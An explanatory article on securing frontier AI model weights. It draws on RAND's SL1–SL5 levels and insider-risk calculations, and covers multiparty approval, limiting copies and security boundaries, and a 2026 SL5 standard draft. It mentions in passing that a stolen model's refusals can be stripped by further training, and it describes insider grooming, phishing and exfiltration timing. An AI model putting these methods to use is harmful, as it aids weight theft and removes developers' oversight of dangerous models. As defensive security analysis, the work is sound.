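# Reducing the number of copies of AI model weights and the people who can access them

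## What is being proposed, and why the weights?

A large AI model, of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. These numbers do nothing useful at first. Training adjusts them over weeks or months, using thousands of chips, until the model gives good answers. A company keeps the finished weights in files, and anyone with the files, suitable chips and a working knowledge of machine learning can run the model.

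Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their day, therefore have an unusual security problem, because a person can copy the most valuable thing they own. One widely recommended solution is to keep the weights in few places, let few people read them, and have everyone else work through software that never gives them access to the whole file. The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND. It described the weights of a frontier model as terabytes in size and likely to grow. One terabyte is about the disk capacity of a good laptop.

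### What a thief gets

Making the weights is expensive, but using them is cheap. Estimates collected by RAND put the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and the engineers' skill. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). These models and prices are old, but they show the large gap between the two costs. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

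The theft also undoes most of the developer's safeguards, as Sella Nevo, the study's first author, explained in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A company that serves its model over the internet can monitor customers' requests and cut off those who seem to be building a weapon, but it can't monitor a copy running on the thief's machines. The stolen model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a modest amount of further training removes that habit. The release of a better model a few months later doesn't help much either, Nevo argued, because a stolen model that can help someone do something terrible will still be able to do so.

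In 2023 the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked permanently onto the internet, and people soon found that its refusals were easy to remove. Nevo did not consider this much of a security failure, since Meta was giving the model to nearly anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented case of actual theft as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public.

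### Why the weights and not the know-how

An AI company has other secrets, including its model architecture, training methods and code. RAND started with the weights partly because they are valuable and partly because they are hard to carry away. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not a terabyte of numbers. Many more people also need to know the architecture, because researchers look for ways to improve it and engineers look for ways to make it run faster. People use the weights constantly, but most uses do not require anyone to read the full set. Much of the training data comes from the public web or commercial sellers, so the company never had exclusive control of it.

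Know-how is harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can give away a training trick in a brief conversation or by leaving it on a screen. At OpenAI, most of the code sat in one shared repository, where anybody with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own job, according to five people familiar with the company's practices cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI replied that this repository does not contain the weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate places with strict access controls. A company can move its weights out of shared storage, but it could never do the same with everything its engineers know.

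However, the size of the file slows a thief down only if someone limits, or at least monitors, what leaves the building. A terabyte takes about thirteen minutes to copy over a fast data-center link of ten gigabits per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time for a covert theft at minutes to hours under present defenses, and proposes ways to extend that to days or years.

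### Who touches the weights

RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model. The study does not match job titles to these settings, but Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris which staff need access, and readers can mostly work out from that who belongs in each setting.

During training, the weights change constantly, and both the model developers and the engineers who maintain the machines can access them. In the research setting, staff work further on a trained model. Some fine-tune it, which means training it a little more for a particular purpose. Others do interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, and the popular software for this gives its users the full weights. In internal use, most employees only put questions to the model, and only the people running the servers can access the weight files. Public service is similar but adds millions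 of customers, who get answers, sometimes with the probabilities behind them. Some also pay to have the model fine-tuned. In the last setting, a customer organization runs the model on its own premises, so its administrators, whom the developer did not hire, can also access the weights.

Raw access means permission to read the weights themselves, which makes copying them trivial. An insider is a person with authorized access who steals the weights, or whose access somebody else uses to steal them, with or without that person's knowledge. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists grievances, ideology and spying for a foreign state among the motives. It adds that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against an insider who is working with a state intelligence service. Some insiders may apply for the job intending to steal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026)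 describes North Korean operatives who got American IT positions under stolen identities.

Loyal staff are a risk too, because a hacker who takes over an engineer's laptop can do what the engineer can do. A company that gives fewer people access has fewer potential traitors and fewer accounts and devices worth hacking, and RAND counts both as benefits. The attack surface is all the people, devices, software and places through which an attacker could get in. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and that finding the bug is a detail.

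### The three steps

Nevo laid out the proposal to Rodriguez and Harris as three steps.

One proposal is to **centralize and track the copies**. No one should have the weights on a laptop. Every copy should be kept in a managed system where the company decides who has access, monitors every interaction, and stops people from copying the file elsewhere. This sounds like the bare minimum, as the interviewer said. Nevo's impression in 2024 was that AI labs were interested and working on it but had not done it comprehensively.

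**One proposal is to cut the number of people with raw access to the weights.** Nevo said that even in the labs he thought took security most seriously, "hundreds of people have access to the weights", which he considered way too many. He roughly estimated that giving access to even fifty highly trusted people would more likely than not lead to a leak.

The "hundreds" figure dates from August 2024. Nevo named no company and gave no exact count, though he had just helped interview senior staff at several of the labs in question. There seems to be no newer public figure. The labs may well have tightened security since then. According to one person who spoke to AsiaOne, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026. The number of people at OpenAI who can read the weights today is not public.

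**Harden the interfaces for everyone else.** Nevo conceded that the labs "genuinely do in some sense need hundreds of people" to work with the weights, and called the trade-off very painful. The way out is to restrict what people with access can do. Chatbot users, for example, already have access to a frontier model's weights, but only through an interface that returns answers. Nevo wants something similar for employees, whether by restricting them to vetted code, capping how much data they can take out, or having them work in a sealed room. In the later *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo asked for such limits on every interface to the weights, including those that insiders use.

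The second step, cutting the access list, would stop many researchers from doing their jobs if a lab didn't also take the third.

### Attackers and security levels

How much security a company needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

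| Level | Attackers it should stop | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who spray attacks at random | Basic access control and logging |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | **Centralization:** weights on access-controlled servers only; the company blocks copies that break the rules, or regularly searches for them |
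| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | **Fewer people and hardened interfaces;** staff can no longer make their own copies |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | **Physical isolation:** separate storage, with few and tightly managed connections |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | **Complete network isolation,** except for weights in production use |

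Protections against insiders first appear at SL3. A company that has thoroughly implemented SL2 keeps its copies of the weights on protected servers, but may still give the whole relevant development team access to them. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

Access tightens sharply at SL3, where staff of any seniority can no longer read the weights directly from their ordinary workstations. RAND suggests that up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with a cap on what comes out, up to 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. That is a large cut from Nevo's "hundreds", but it could still leave dozens of people with some form of access.

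The isolation at SL4 and SL5 is different because it changes how companies build and run data centers. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. It argues that developers could build such a site today with proven technology, including links that physically carry data in only one direction, if they accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry. The scale's terms are still in use, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is named after the highest level.

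### Where the levels come from

Much of the case for reducing copies and access relies on this one study, so it matters how RAND arrived at its levels. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their concluding chapter). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from government, six from the security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier labs. Two were specialists in insider threats, which seems too few given how much of the advice concerns insiders.

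RAND's researchers also searched academic papers, government guidance and press reports for real cases of each kind of attack, and ended up with a list of 38 ways to steal weights. The experts scored how feasible each one would be for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, and debated the scores at in-person workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average. The researchers then generally placed each defense at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks, and adjusted the result over further rounds of consultation.

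So the levels are organized expert judgment. Nobody has measured whether a company where 30 people can read the weights loses them less often than one where 300 can, and nobody could have, because there are no confirmed thefts to count. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, including on centralization, and differed over minor details of SL3. They disagreed substantially about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

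They also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks. The RAND report did not settle the question, but suggested that better interfaces would make the disagreement matter much less.

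## How much does the risk fall when fewer people have access?

The experts who advised RAND disagreed about how short the access list has to be. A calculation that Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose the head of an AI company gives 50 employees raw access to the weights, and is 98 percent confident that each one would never steal them. Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 such people. Even with 50 such people, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak.

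The same calculation works for any list. If *n* people have raw access and each has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives results for four list sizes. It uses Nevo's 2 percent, then two lower figures for staff who are 20 times and 200 times less likely to leak.

| Chance that any one person leaks | 500 people | 100 people | 50 people | 20 people |
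|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99.9% | 87% | 64% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

How much the risk falls depends on the expected number of leakers, which is the number of people with access (n) times each person's chance of leaking (p). If 500 people each have a 2 percent chance, a company should expect ten leakers. Cutting the list to 100 still leaves an expected two, and one is enough to leak the weights, so the risk only drops from near certainty to 87 percent. If each person's chance is 0.1 percent, the same cut lowers the expected number from 0.5 to 0.1 and the risk from 39 percent to about 10 percent. Once the expected number is well below one, the risk falls almost in proportion to the number of people with access.

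So a moderate cut helps least when the risk per person is highest. At 2 percent per person, a company would have to cut access to five people to bring the risk of a theft down to about 10 percent. Going from 500 people to 100 would still help somewhat, because it would reduce the expected number of thieves from ten to two, and two would probably supply fewer buyers. But that benefit mostly disappears if the first thief puts the weights on the public internet.

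### Is 2 percent realistic?

Nevo called the estimate somewhat simplistic but still useful. The 2 percent reflects how well an executive can know fifty people. It looks far too high as a rate of actual theft, because it would mean ten thieves at a lab where 500 people have access. The public record showed no confirmed theft as of December 2025. Some thefts may be secret, but it seems unlikely that the thefts of ten people per lab would all stay secret.

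Nevo's figure also has no time period, and the choice of period changes the answer a lot. If 2 percent is the chance that someone leaks at some point in a ten-year career, the chance in any single year is about 0.2 percent, and the yearly risk for a list of 50 people is about 10 percent, not 64 percent. But if 0.1 percent is a yearly figure, the 4.9 percent in the table for 50 people becomes 22 percent over five years (250 person-years).

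A company can therefore reduce its exposure by shortening the time people hold access, as well as by giving access to fewer people. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, nobody has permanent access, and staff must renew their permissions periodically. This helps most with people who no longer need the weights and have forgotten that they can still read them, but it won't stop a patient thief from renewing their access.

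An executive could be right about the values of all 50 employees and still lose the weights, because *p* also depends on whether an employee can be deceived or blackmailed. RAND points out that a recruiter does not need to say who they work for or what they want. They might pose as a journalist to an employee who thinks the company should be more open, or offer a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast. Nevo described how a recruiter can spend months asking for small favors that seem harmless and then, when the employee finally refuses one, threaten to report everything the employee has already done.

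### Evidence from convicted spies

Nobody has a record of people who stole model weights, so the nearest substitute is people who stole other secrets. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) found 83 publicly known cases of people who took material from the US Defense Department without permission, were arrested after November 1985, and were convicted by the end of 2017.

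To estimate *p* from the 83 thieves, we also need the number of people who could have stolen something and didn't. Suppose this was one million people at any one time, which is probably too low for a department of that size. The convictions then come to about 2.6 per million people per year, or 26 per million over a ten-year career. The 0.01 percent in the table is about four times the ten-year figure, and Nevo's 2 percent is about 770 times that figure.

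That gap is enormous, but there are good reasons to think *p* is higher for people with access to weights. Convictions give only a minimum count of spies. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 known offenders and considered it certain that others remain unknown. Spies can also operate for years before they are caught. Of the 79 thieves whose careers Jaros and colleagues could date, 47 were active for more than two years before their arrest, and 11 for more than ten. Most importantly, everyone with raw access to a frontier model has something worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while the typical soldier or clerk has nothing that a foreign government would pay much for.

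Other differences lower the estimate. Of the 45 thieves whose methods Jaros and colleagues know, 17 carried the material out in a container such as a briefcase or gym bag, seven hid it on their bodies, and ten memorized it, which no one could do with a terabyte of numbers. Also, 28 of the 83 dealt at some point with an undercover agent, so some may never have found a real buyer.

The study warns that its results may not apply to other government agencies or to private companies. In my view, the figures also cannot show whether *p* is closer to 0.1 or 0.01 percent, but they do make 2 percent look high for an ordinary employee. They are little help in estimating *p* for an employee whom an intelligence service has spent a year getting to know.

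Only nine of the 83 chose or kept a job in order to steal. The researchers found no sign of such a plan in the other 74, which suggests that most thieves would have passed an honest screening on the day they were hired. Screening therefore has to continue after hiring, and RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for everyone with access to the weights. That means 100 screenings a year for 50 people and 1,000 for 500. Screenings will probably be less thorough when there are more of them, so a shorter list can lower *p* as well as *n*.

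In 32 of the 83 cases, somebody noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. Twenty thieves had suffered a setback at work that contributed to their decision to steal, such as a demotion or the loss of a security clearance. Taking access away from several hundred researchers might have a similar effect on some of them, so a company that plans to do this should explain its decision well and make sure that access ends on the day it says.

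### Who stays on the list, and who does the choosing

The formula assumes the same *p* for everyone, but real people differ. If 90 people on a list of 100 each have a 0.01 percent chance of leaking and the other ten each have a 1 percent chance, the overall risk is 10.4 percent. Removing 80 of the lower-risk people only reduces it to 9.7 percent, while removing just the ten higher-risk people reduces it to 0.9 percent.

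The company doesn't know who the ten are. Jaros and colleagues found no demographic profile of a thief, except that 79 of the 83 were men, and a company can't base an access policy on that. It will instead keep access for the people who need the weights for their work. If whether people need the weights is unrelated to how honest they are, the risk should fall on average about as much as in the table.

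Nevo described recruitment as "a numbers game", since no organization can get to every employee, and gave this as a reason to limit the access list. How much a shorter list helps depends on whether the attacker knows who is on it. Suppose an intelligence service can approach 20 people, each with a 2 percent chance of agreeing. If it knows who has raw access, its chance of success is 33 percent whether the list has 500 names or 20. If it has to pick at random from a company of 2,000 employees, its chance is about 10 percent when 500 of them have access and 1 percent when 50 do.

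Keeping secret who has access could therefore be as valuable as reducing the number of people who have it. That seems hard because researchers sign papers and describe their jobs online. According to RAND, recruiters often first approach targets with a fake business or academic proposal, and professional conferences are a well-known place to meet targets.

A shorter list also lets the attacker concentrate on each person. The people who keep access are likely to be the senior engineers who run the training and the servers, and a recruiter can study 20 of them much more closely than 500. Suppose this attention triples the chance that each one leaks, from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The risk from 20 people is then 5.8 percent instead of 2.0, which is slightly worse than the risk from 50 people whom nobody is studying but still far below the 39 percent for 500. RAND's SL5 benchmark addresses this problem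 by including personal protection for staff who handle sensitive material.

However, most known spies volunteered. In the Defense Department cases, 47 people volunteered and unauthorized recipients approached 24. Herbig found that 60 percent of the 67 Americans who began spying after 1990 were volunteers, and their most common first step was to contact a foreign embassy. An attacker doesn't need to identify volunteers or find time to recruit them, so the risk from volunteers does grow with the number of people who have access.

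To combine the two roughly, suppose volunteers account for 60 percent of the risk when 100 people are on the access list, and the other 40 percent comes from a recruiter who knows their names and can make a fixed number of approaches. Cutting the list to 20 would remove about half of the risk, whereas the simple formula, at 0.1 percent per person, gives a cut of four-fifths. I wouldn't rely much on the exact split, since the weights of a frontier model may attract far more professional recruiters than the average military document does.

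### When the employee is innocent

An attacker may not need a disloyal employee. In the breach of the password company LastPass, the attackers started by exploiting a flaw in media software on the personal computer of an employee who had not agreed to help them. RAND notes that a fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

Headcount affects the risk of phishing for a slightly different reason. A recruiter has to spend weeks on each target and risks exposure every time, while sending a fake login page to everyone on the list takes little effort. If each person has a 1 percent chance of falling for it, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of getting at least one account from a list of 500 people, a 39 percent chance from a list of 50, and an 18 percent chance from a list of 20. The attacker can also try again next month with a better fake.

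But this model only applies to mistakes that people make independently. Staff at one company tend to use the same laptops, browser and login system. An attacker who knows an unreported flaw in any of these may be able to get into all 500 accounts, or all 20, with the same tool. Cutting the list does very little to prevent that. RAND expects the most capable states to have many such flaws in reserve, so a shorter list protects less against them than against a criminal gang sending fake emails.

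Temporary permissions are more useful against hackers than against disloyal employees. Suppose 50 people are on the access list but only five have an active permission on a given day. A hacker who gets into a random laptop belonging to one of the 50 has a one in ten chance of finding access that works immediately. A disloyal employee on the list knows when their own permission will be active and can wait until then.

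### Requiring two people

A company can also require at least two people to approve a sensitive action, a rule called multiparty authorization, so that one dishonest person can't get the weights out alone. Nevo mentioned designs that would stop even a small group from doing so.

The benefit is easy to calculate if we make some generous assumptions. Let 50 people have access, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least one is disloyal is 4.9 percent. The chance that at least two are is:

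1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = about 0.12 percent

The extra term removes the cases with exactly one disloyal person. Cutting the list from 50 people to 20 while letting each of them act alone only lowers the risk to 2.0 percent. On these numbers, the two-person rule reduces the risk far more than removing 30 people from the list.

| Chance that any one person is disloyal | 50 people, one can act alone | 20 people, one can act alone | 50 people, two needed | 20 people, two needed |
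|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 33% | 26% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |

Shortening the access list and adding a two-person rule work well together. When *p* is low, halving the list halves the risk from a lone thief, but it cuts the number of possible pairs, and so the risk from a pair, to about a quarter. At 2 percent per person, a two-person rule still leaves a 26 percent risk with 50 people. If staff were that unreliable, a company would need both measures and probably several others.

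The 0.12 percent figure holds only if the rule covers every way of taking the weights, including those available to administrators and AI agents missing from the official list. RAND's version at SL3 is narrower. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, such as the software that controls access to the weights. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each authorized copy of the full weights. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to get around the rule, for example with a button that forces a change through or by opening the files directly, which would let one person copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

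The figure also depends on people becoming disloyal independently of one another, and Herbig's cases show that they often don't. Marta Velazquez, already an agent for Cuba, befriended a fellow student named Ana Montes and recruited her. Montes later became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years. Family or friends recruited 40 percent of the recruited spies who began after 1990. Of the 62 offenders who had no security clearance when they started, 21 had an accomplice with access to classified information.

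These cases are weaker evidence against the two-person rule than they seem. Velazquez and Montes worked for different agencies, so neither could have approved the other's requests, and a spouse who helps at home can't approve requests either. To get around the rule, a thief needs an accomplice on the same access list, and we can't tell from these examples how often that happens.

Under a two-person rule, a thief could get approval from a careless colleague who doesn't read the request, as well as from a disloyal one. If one disloyal employee in ten can get a colleague's approval by recruiting, deceiving or rushing them, the risk of theft rises from 0.12 to about 0.6 percent for a group of 50 people who each have a 0.1 percent chance of being disloyal. That is still lower than the 2.0 percent risk for a group of 20 who can act alone. The two-person rule remains safer than the smaller group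 until a disloyal employee can get approval about 39 percent of the time.

One error in the estimate makes the risk look higher than it is. Two disloyal people on the same access list may work for different buyers or never learn about each other, so their presence alone doesn't produce a theft.

Hijacked accounts are harder to defend against, because an attacker who can take over one employee's laptop can often take over a second. The attacker could then propose a change from one laptop and approve it from the other in the middle of the night. At SL4, RAND calls for a delay of at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that other people have time to see the change and block it. SL4 also calls for guards and electronic systems to stop any one or two people from physically reaching the machines without further approval.

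### RAND's limits and the argument over the low tens

RAND's SL3 limits allow 100 people to work through an output limit, 50 to work on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. If everyone had unrestricted raw access and a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, the risk of a leak from each group would be 9.5, 4.9 and 2.0 percent respectively. In practice, the output limit or isolated network is supposed to stop a dishonest researcher from leaving with the file, and people who can make copies need approval from others. The headcount limits are there in case those barriers fail.

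Headcount also affects how well an output limit works. RAND gives the example of a researcher who is allowed to take out one gigabyte a month. Alone, that person would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled 100 such accounts could do it in ten months. RAND also suggests a firm limit on the number of accounts and uses 50 as its example, although its access rules allow 100 people. With 50 accounts, the same theft would take 20 months. These figures are best treated as approximate.

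Different estimates of *p* may also explain why some experts insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people and others saw no need for such a cut. Suppose two experts agree that the risk of a leak must stay below 1 percent. If one thinks each employee has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, at most ten people can have access, while the other, who thinks the chance is 0.01 percent, can allow 100. At Nevo's 2 percent, even one person is too many. All of them could be reasoning correctly from their own estimates, and no existing data would show which estimate is right.

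A working two-person rule would make their disagreement much less important. Under the same 1 percent target, the expert whose estimate is 0.1 percent could allow nearly 150 people access instead of ten. Even if one thief in ten could get a colleague's approval, about 75 people could still have access.

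## Which copies can be removed, and what does that achieve?

A short access list protects only the copies it covers. If a developer lets only 20 people read the weights in its main store, but a researcher has left a second copy on an ordinary server, a thief will try that server. RAND warns that a company can secure its systems comprehensively and still lose the weights through an extra, less secure copy.

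Frontier developers have many copies, mostly for good reasons. They fall into six kinds.

| Kind of copy | Why it exists | Can it go? |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | To restart training after a crash | Most of them, within days |
| Research copies | Experiments, fine-tuning, compression | Most, if researchers share a central copy |
| Backups | To recover from fire, error or sabotage | All but one or two |
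| Production replicas | To answer users' requests | Only if the company serves fewer users |
| Copies at cloud partners | The developer rents chips, or sells through the cloud company | Only if the developer has enough data centers of its own |
| Copies on customer or government premises | The customer won't or can't send its data out | Often for businesses, rarely for classified networks |

A checkpoint is a snapshot of the model that a company saves during training. Large training runs crash often. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. A company that saved a checkpoint every half hour and never deleted any would have about 2,600 after 54 days, and the last few hundred might be nearly as good as the finished model. The company needs only the newest few to restart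 after a crash. Researchers like to keep some older checkpoints to study how a model learns, but those can go into the protected store.

Companies can easily forget that checkpoints need to be kept secret. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, by the American think tank FAI, lists gaps in current standards, including that they don't define weights and checkpoints as critical data. A data center could therefore pass its security audit while keeping nearly finished models in ordinary storage.

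Research copies pile up because every fine-tuned version is a complete model, so someone who tries 20 variants may leave 20 full sets of weights behind. Researchers can often save only a small file of changes instead and apply it to a central copy when needed. Compressed versions count as copies too. According to RAND, models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which shrinks a terabyte of ordinary 16-bit weights to 250 gigabytes. A search for files identical to the original would miss both the compressed and the fine-tuned versions. Deleting a file also doesn't remove it from the server's backups, so a cleanup has to include them.

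A simple rule of "fewer copies" can't work for production replicas, because the number a company needs depends on demand. A replica is a copy of the weights loaded in the memory of chips that are serving users, and each replica of a large model needs several chips. Meta ran the biggest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 16 chips in two machines. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips could run 6,250 replicas at once. If demand doubles, the company needs roughly twice as many replicas, unless it finds a way to run the model more efficiently.

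### Counting boundaries instead of copies

It is better to reduce the number of security boundaries than the number of copies. A security boundary is a set of systems that a company protects and administers together, so that one successful break-in exposes everything inside. A thief needs only one copy, so adding another replica to a data center that already holds 6,249 doesn't help someone who has broken in. Putting a copy in another data center with weaker security could help a thief a lot.

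The formula for people with access also works for boundaries, if breaches are independent. The number of boundaries replaces the number of people, and each boundary's yearly chance of a breach replaces each person's chance of leaking.

Suppose a developer has three main data centers, each with a 1 percent chance of a breach per year. It has also forgotten about four copies of the weights: two on old research servers, one in a backup at a former cloud provider, and one on a contractor's machine. Each of these has a 5 percent chance of a breach per year. These figures are invented, but a forgotten copy is probably easier to steal, since nobody updates the software around it or reads the logs.

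| What the developer does | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Runs ten times as many replicas in the same three data centers | 21% |
| Merges the three data centers into one | 19% |
| Deletes the four forgotten copies | 3.0% |
| Merges the data centers and deletes the forgotten copies | 1.0% |

Deleting four files reduces the risk by 18 percentage points, while closing two data centers reduces it by less than two points, so the developer should start by deleting the files.

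Merging is also less certain to help, because the merged site's risk may not stay at 1 percent. The risk could fall, since a security team of 60 could all work at one site instead of 20 at each, but it could also rise, since more staff and suppliers would enter that site. In this example, merging reduces the overall risk only if the combined site's risk stays below about 3 percent.

Separate sites are rarely independent, either, because they tend to share a login system, software suppliers and a few senior administrators. Suppose half of each data center's 1 percent risk comes from a shared flaw that would open all three. The combined risk is then 2.0 percent instead of 3.0, and closing two of them lowers it by only one percentage point. For a hacker who takes over the central administration system, three data centers may be a single boundary. One building can also contain several boundaries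 if the systems inside have different administrators and no connection to each other.

### When fewer copies do harm

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, but a developer loses its model only if every copy is destroyed. Suppose that each year, each store has a 1 percent chance of theft and a separate 1 percent chance of destruction by fire, ransomware or an administrator's mistake.

| Number of stores | Chance of theft | Chance of losing every copy |
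|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.0001% |

The second store makes losing the model a hundred times less likely but adds one percentage point of theft risk. A third store adds another point and barely lowers the chance of loss. A developer can retrain a lost model, at great expense, but can't recall a stolen one, so it should treat a given chance of theft as worse than the same chance of loss.

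A good compromise is to keep an encrypted backup on a disconnected machine and store the key elsewhere, so that a thief would have to steal both. But RAND's SL5 benchmark forbids any system for recovering lost keys, so a company that follows it would lose the model if it lost the key to its last copy.

If the public is served from one site, a power failure there stops the service for everyone. A company that promises its customers constant service therefore needs at least two serving sites, even if using only one would reduce the risk of theft.

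Putting several different models behind one boundary also makes a single failure worse. If five models sit in five separate boundaries, each with a 1 percent chance of a breach, the company has a 4.9 percent chance of losing at least one and almost no chance of losing all five. If they share one boundary, the company has a 1 percent chance of losing all five. The average number of stolen models is the same in both cases. But if one model is far more dangerous than the rest, it should have its own boundary, with fewer people and connections than the other four need.

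### What RAND asks for at each level

At SL2, RAND accepts that untracked copies may exist, such as those researchers made on another server. In the example above, most of the benefit comes from RAND's rule that companies must block or find such copies.

Some developers may not have got this far. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, said in her May 2025 talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She estimated informally that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while some were much further behind. The weights may have been removed from those devices since then.

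At SL3, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed stores, such as one each for training, research and production. The executive and colleagues who must approve each new full copy can approve a fixed number in advance, so a company running 6,250 replicas doesn't need a separate approval for each one. The machines that hold the weights may not run less secure software or serve a cloud provider's other customers.

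RAND also suggests adding a fake copy. The company would leave it on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to use, and an alarm would go off if someone opened it. Many experts think such traps don't work.

At SL4, the physically separate setup that holds the weights can be a single device or a whole data center, and there can be several setups. RAND's requirements therefore in effect secure the boundary around each setup without limiting the number of copies inside. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements because the developer's hardware needs at least a room of its own.

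At SL5, a developer can choose between two kinds of storage. RAND expects training, and research that needs the weights directly, to take place on a network with no connection to the outside world. It proposes serving users from sealed devices modeled on hardware security modules, which are tamperproof boxes that use a secret key without ever revealing it. The AI version would hold the full weights and only answer requests and fine-tune the model, and even its owner could not get the weights out.

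Sealed devices would let the number of copies grow with demand, but each device would have to be secured separately. To keep the yearly chance of a breach in any of 1,000 devices below 1 percent, each device's chance would have to be no more than about 0.001 percent. A single design flaw could also affect all of them. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device, and it did not settle whether one device should be able to copy its weights to another.

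### The 2026 SL5 standard

The most detailed plan for the top level is now the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force published as a preliminary draft in March 2026. According to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is to let American labs switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that labs have this option by 2028 or 2029. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, although being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

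The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes two layers of isolation. The outer layer is a private network with no connection to the internet, which can link several data centers and offices over encrypted lines. Each line needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which sit inside this network and are more isolated. Any work that needs the weights directly, including training, running the model and studying its internals, has to happen in an enclave.

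The outer network contains nothing that the public can reach. The draft's main use case is a lab close to fully automating AI research, which earns more by using its best model for research than by serving customers with it. Because the public doesn't get the protected model, public demand no longer increases the number of replicas. A developer could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centers. In 2025, Thiergart, who is also the draft's first author, had asked whether labs could keep running models at SL5 at all. The draft concludes that they could for internal use.

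Each enclave must fit in one physical facility. A company can have several enclaves but can't connect them directly by network, so an intruder in one can't simply move to the next. In the formula's terms, the rule makes the boundaries more independent.

This restriction conflicts with how developers may want to train large models, which is to have several data centers work on the same run and constantly exchange updates. Any data above an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule. One speculative idea is to synchronize the sites once a day by carrying storage devices between them. Moving one terabyte a day this way averages about 93 megabits per second, roughly what a household internet connection might provide. The task force lists the problem as an open question and asks for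 better ideas.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying out the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft doesn't yet specify the limit. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need to take out. The draft suggests making those results smaller, for example by sending out only a model's answer, without its written reasoning.

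The draft is also meant to limit the damage to productivity. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program needs testing and a digital signature first. In the outer network they can try out ideas quickly, even with code that hasn't had a full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment. They can also work from an office in San Francisco if it meets the physical security rules. Thiergart had argued that the extreme compartmentalization of government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that almost no frontier engineers want to move to a data center in the desert.

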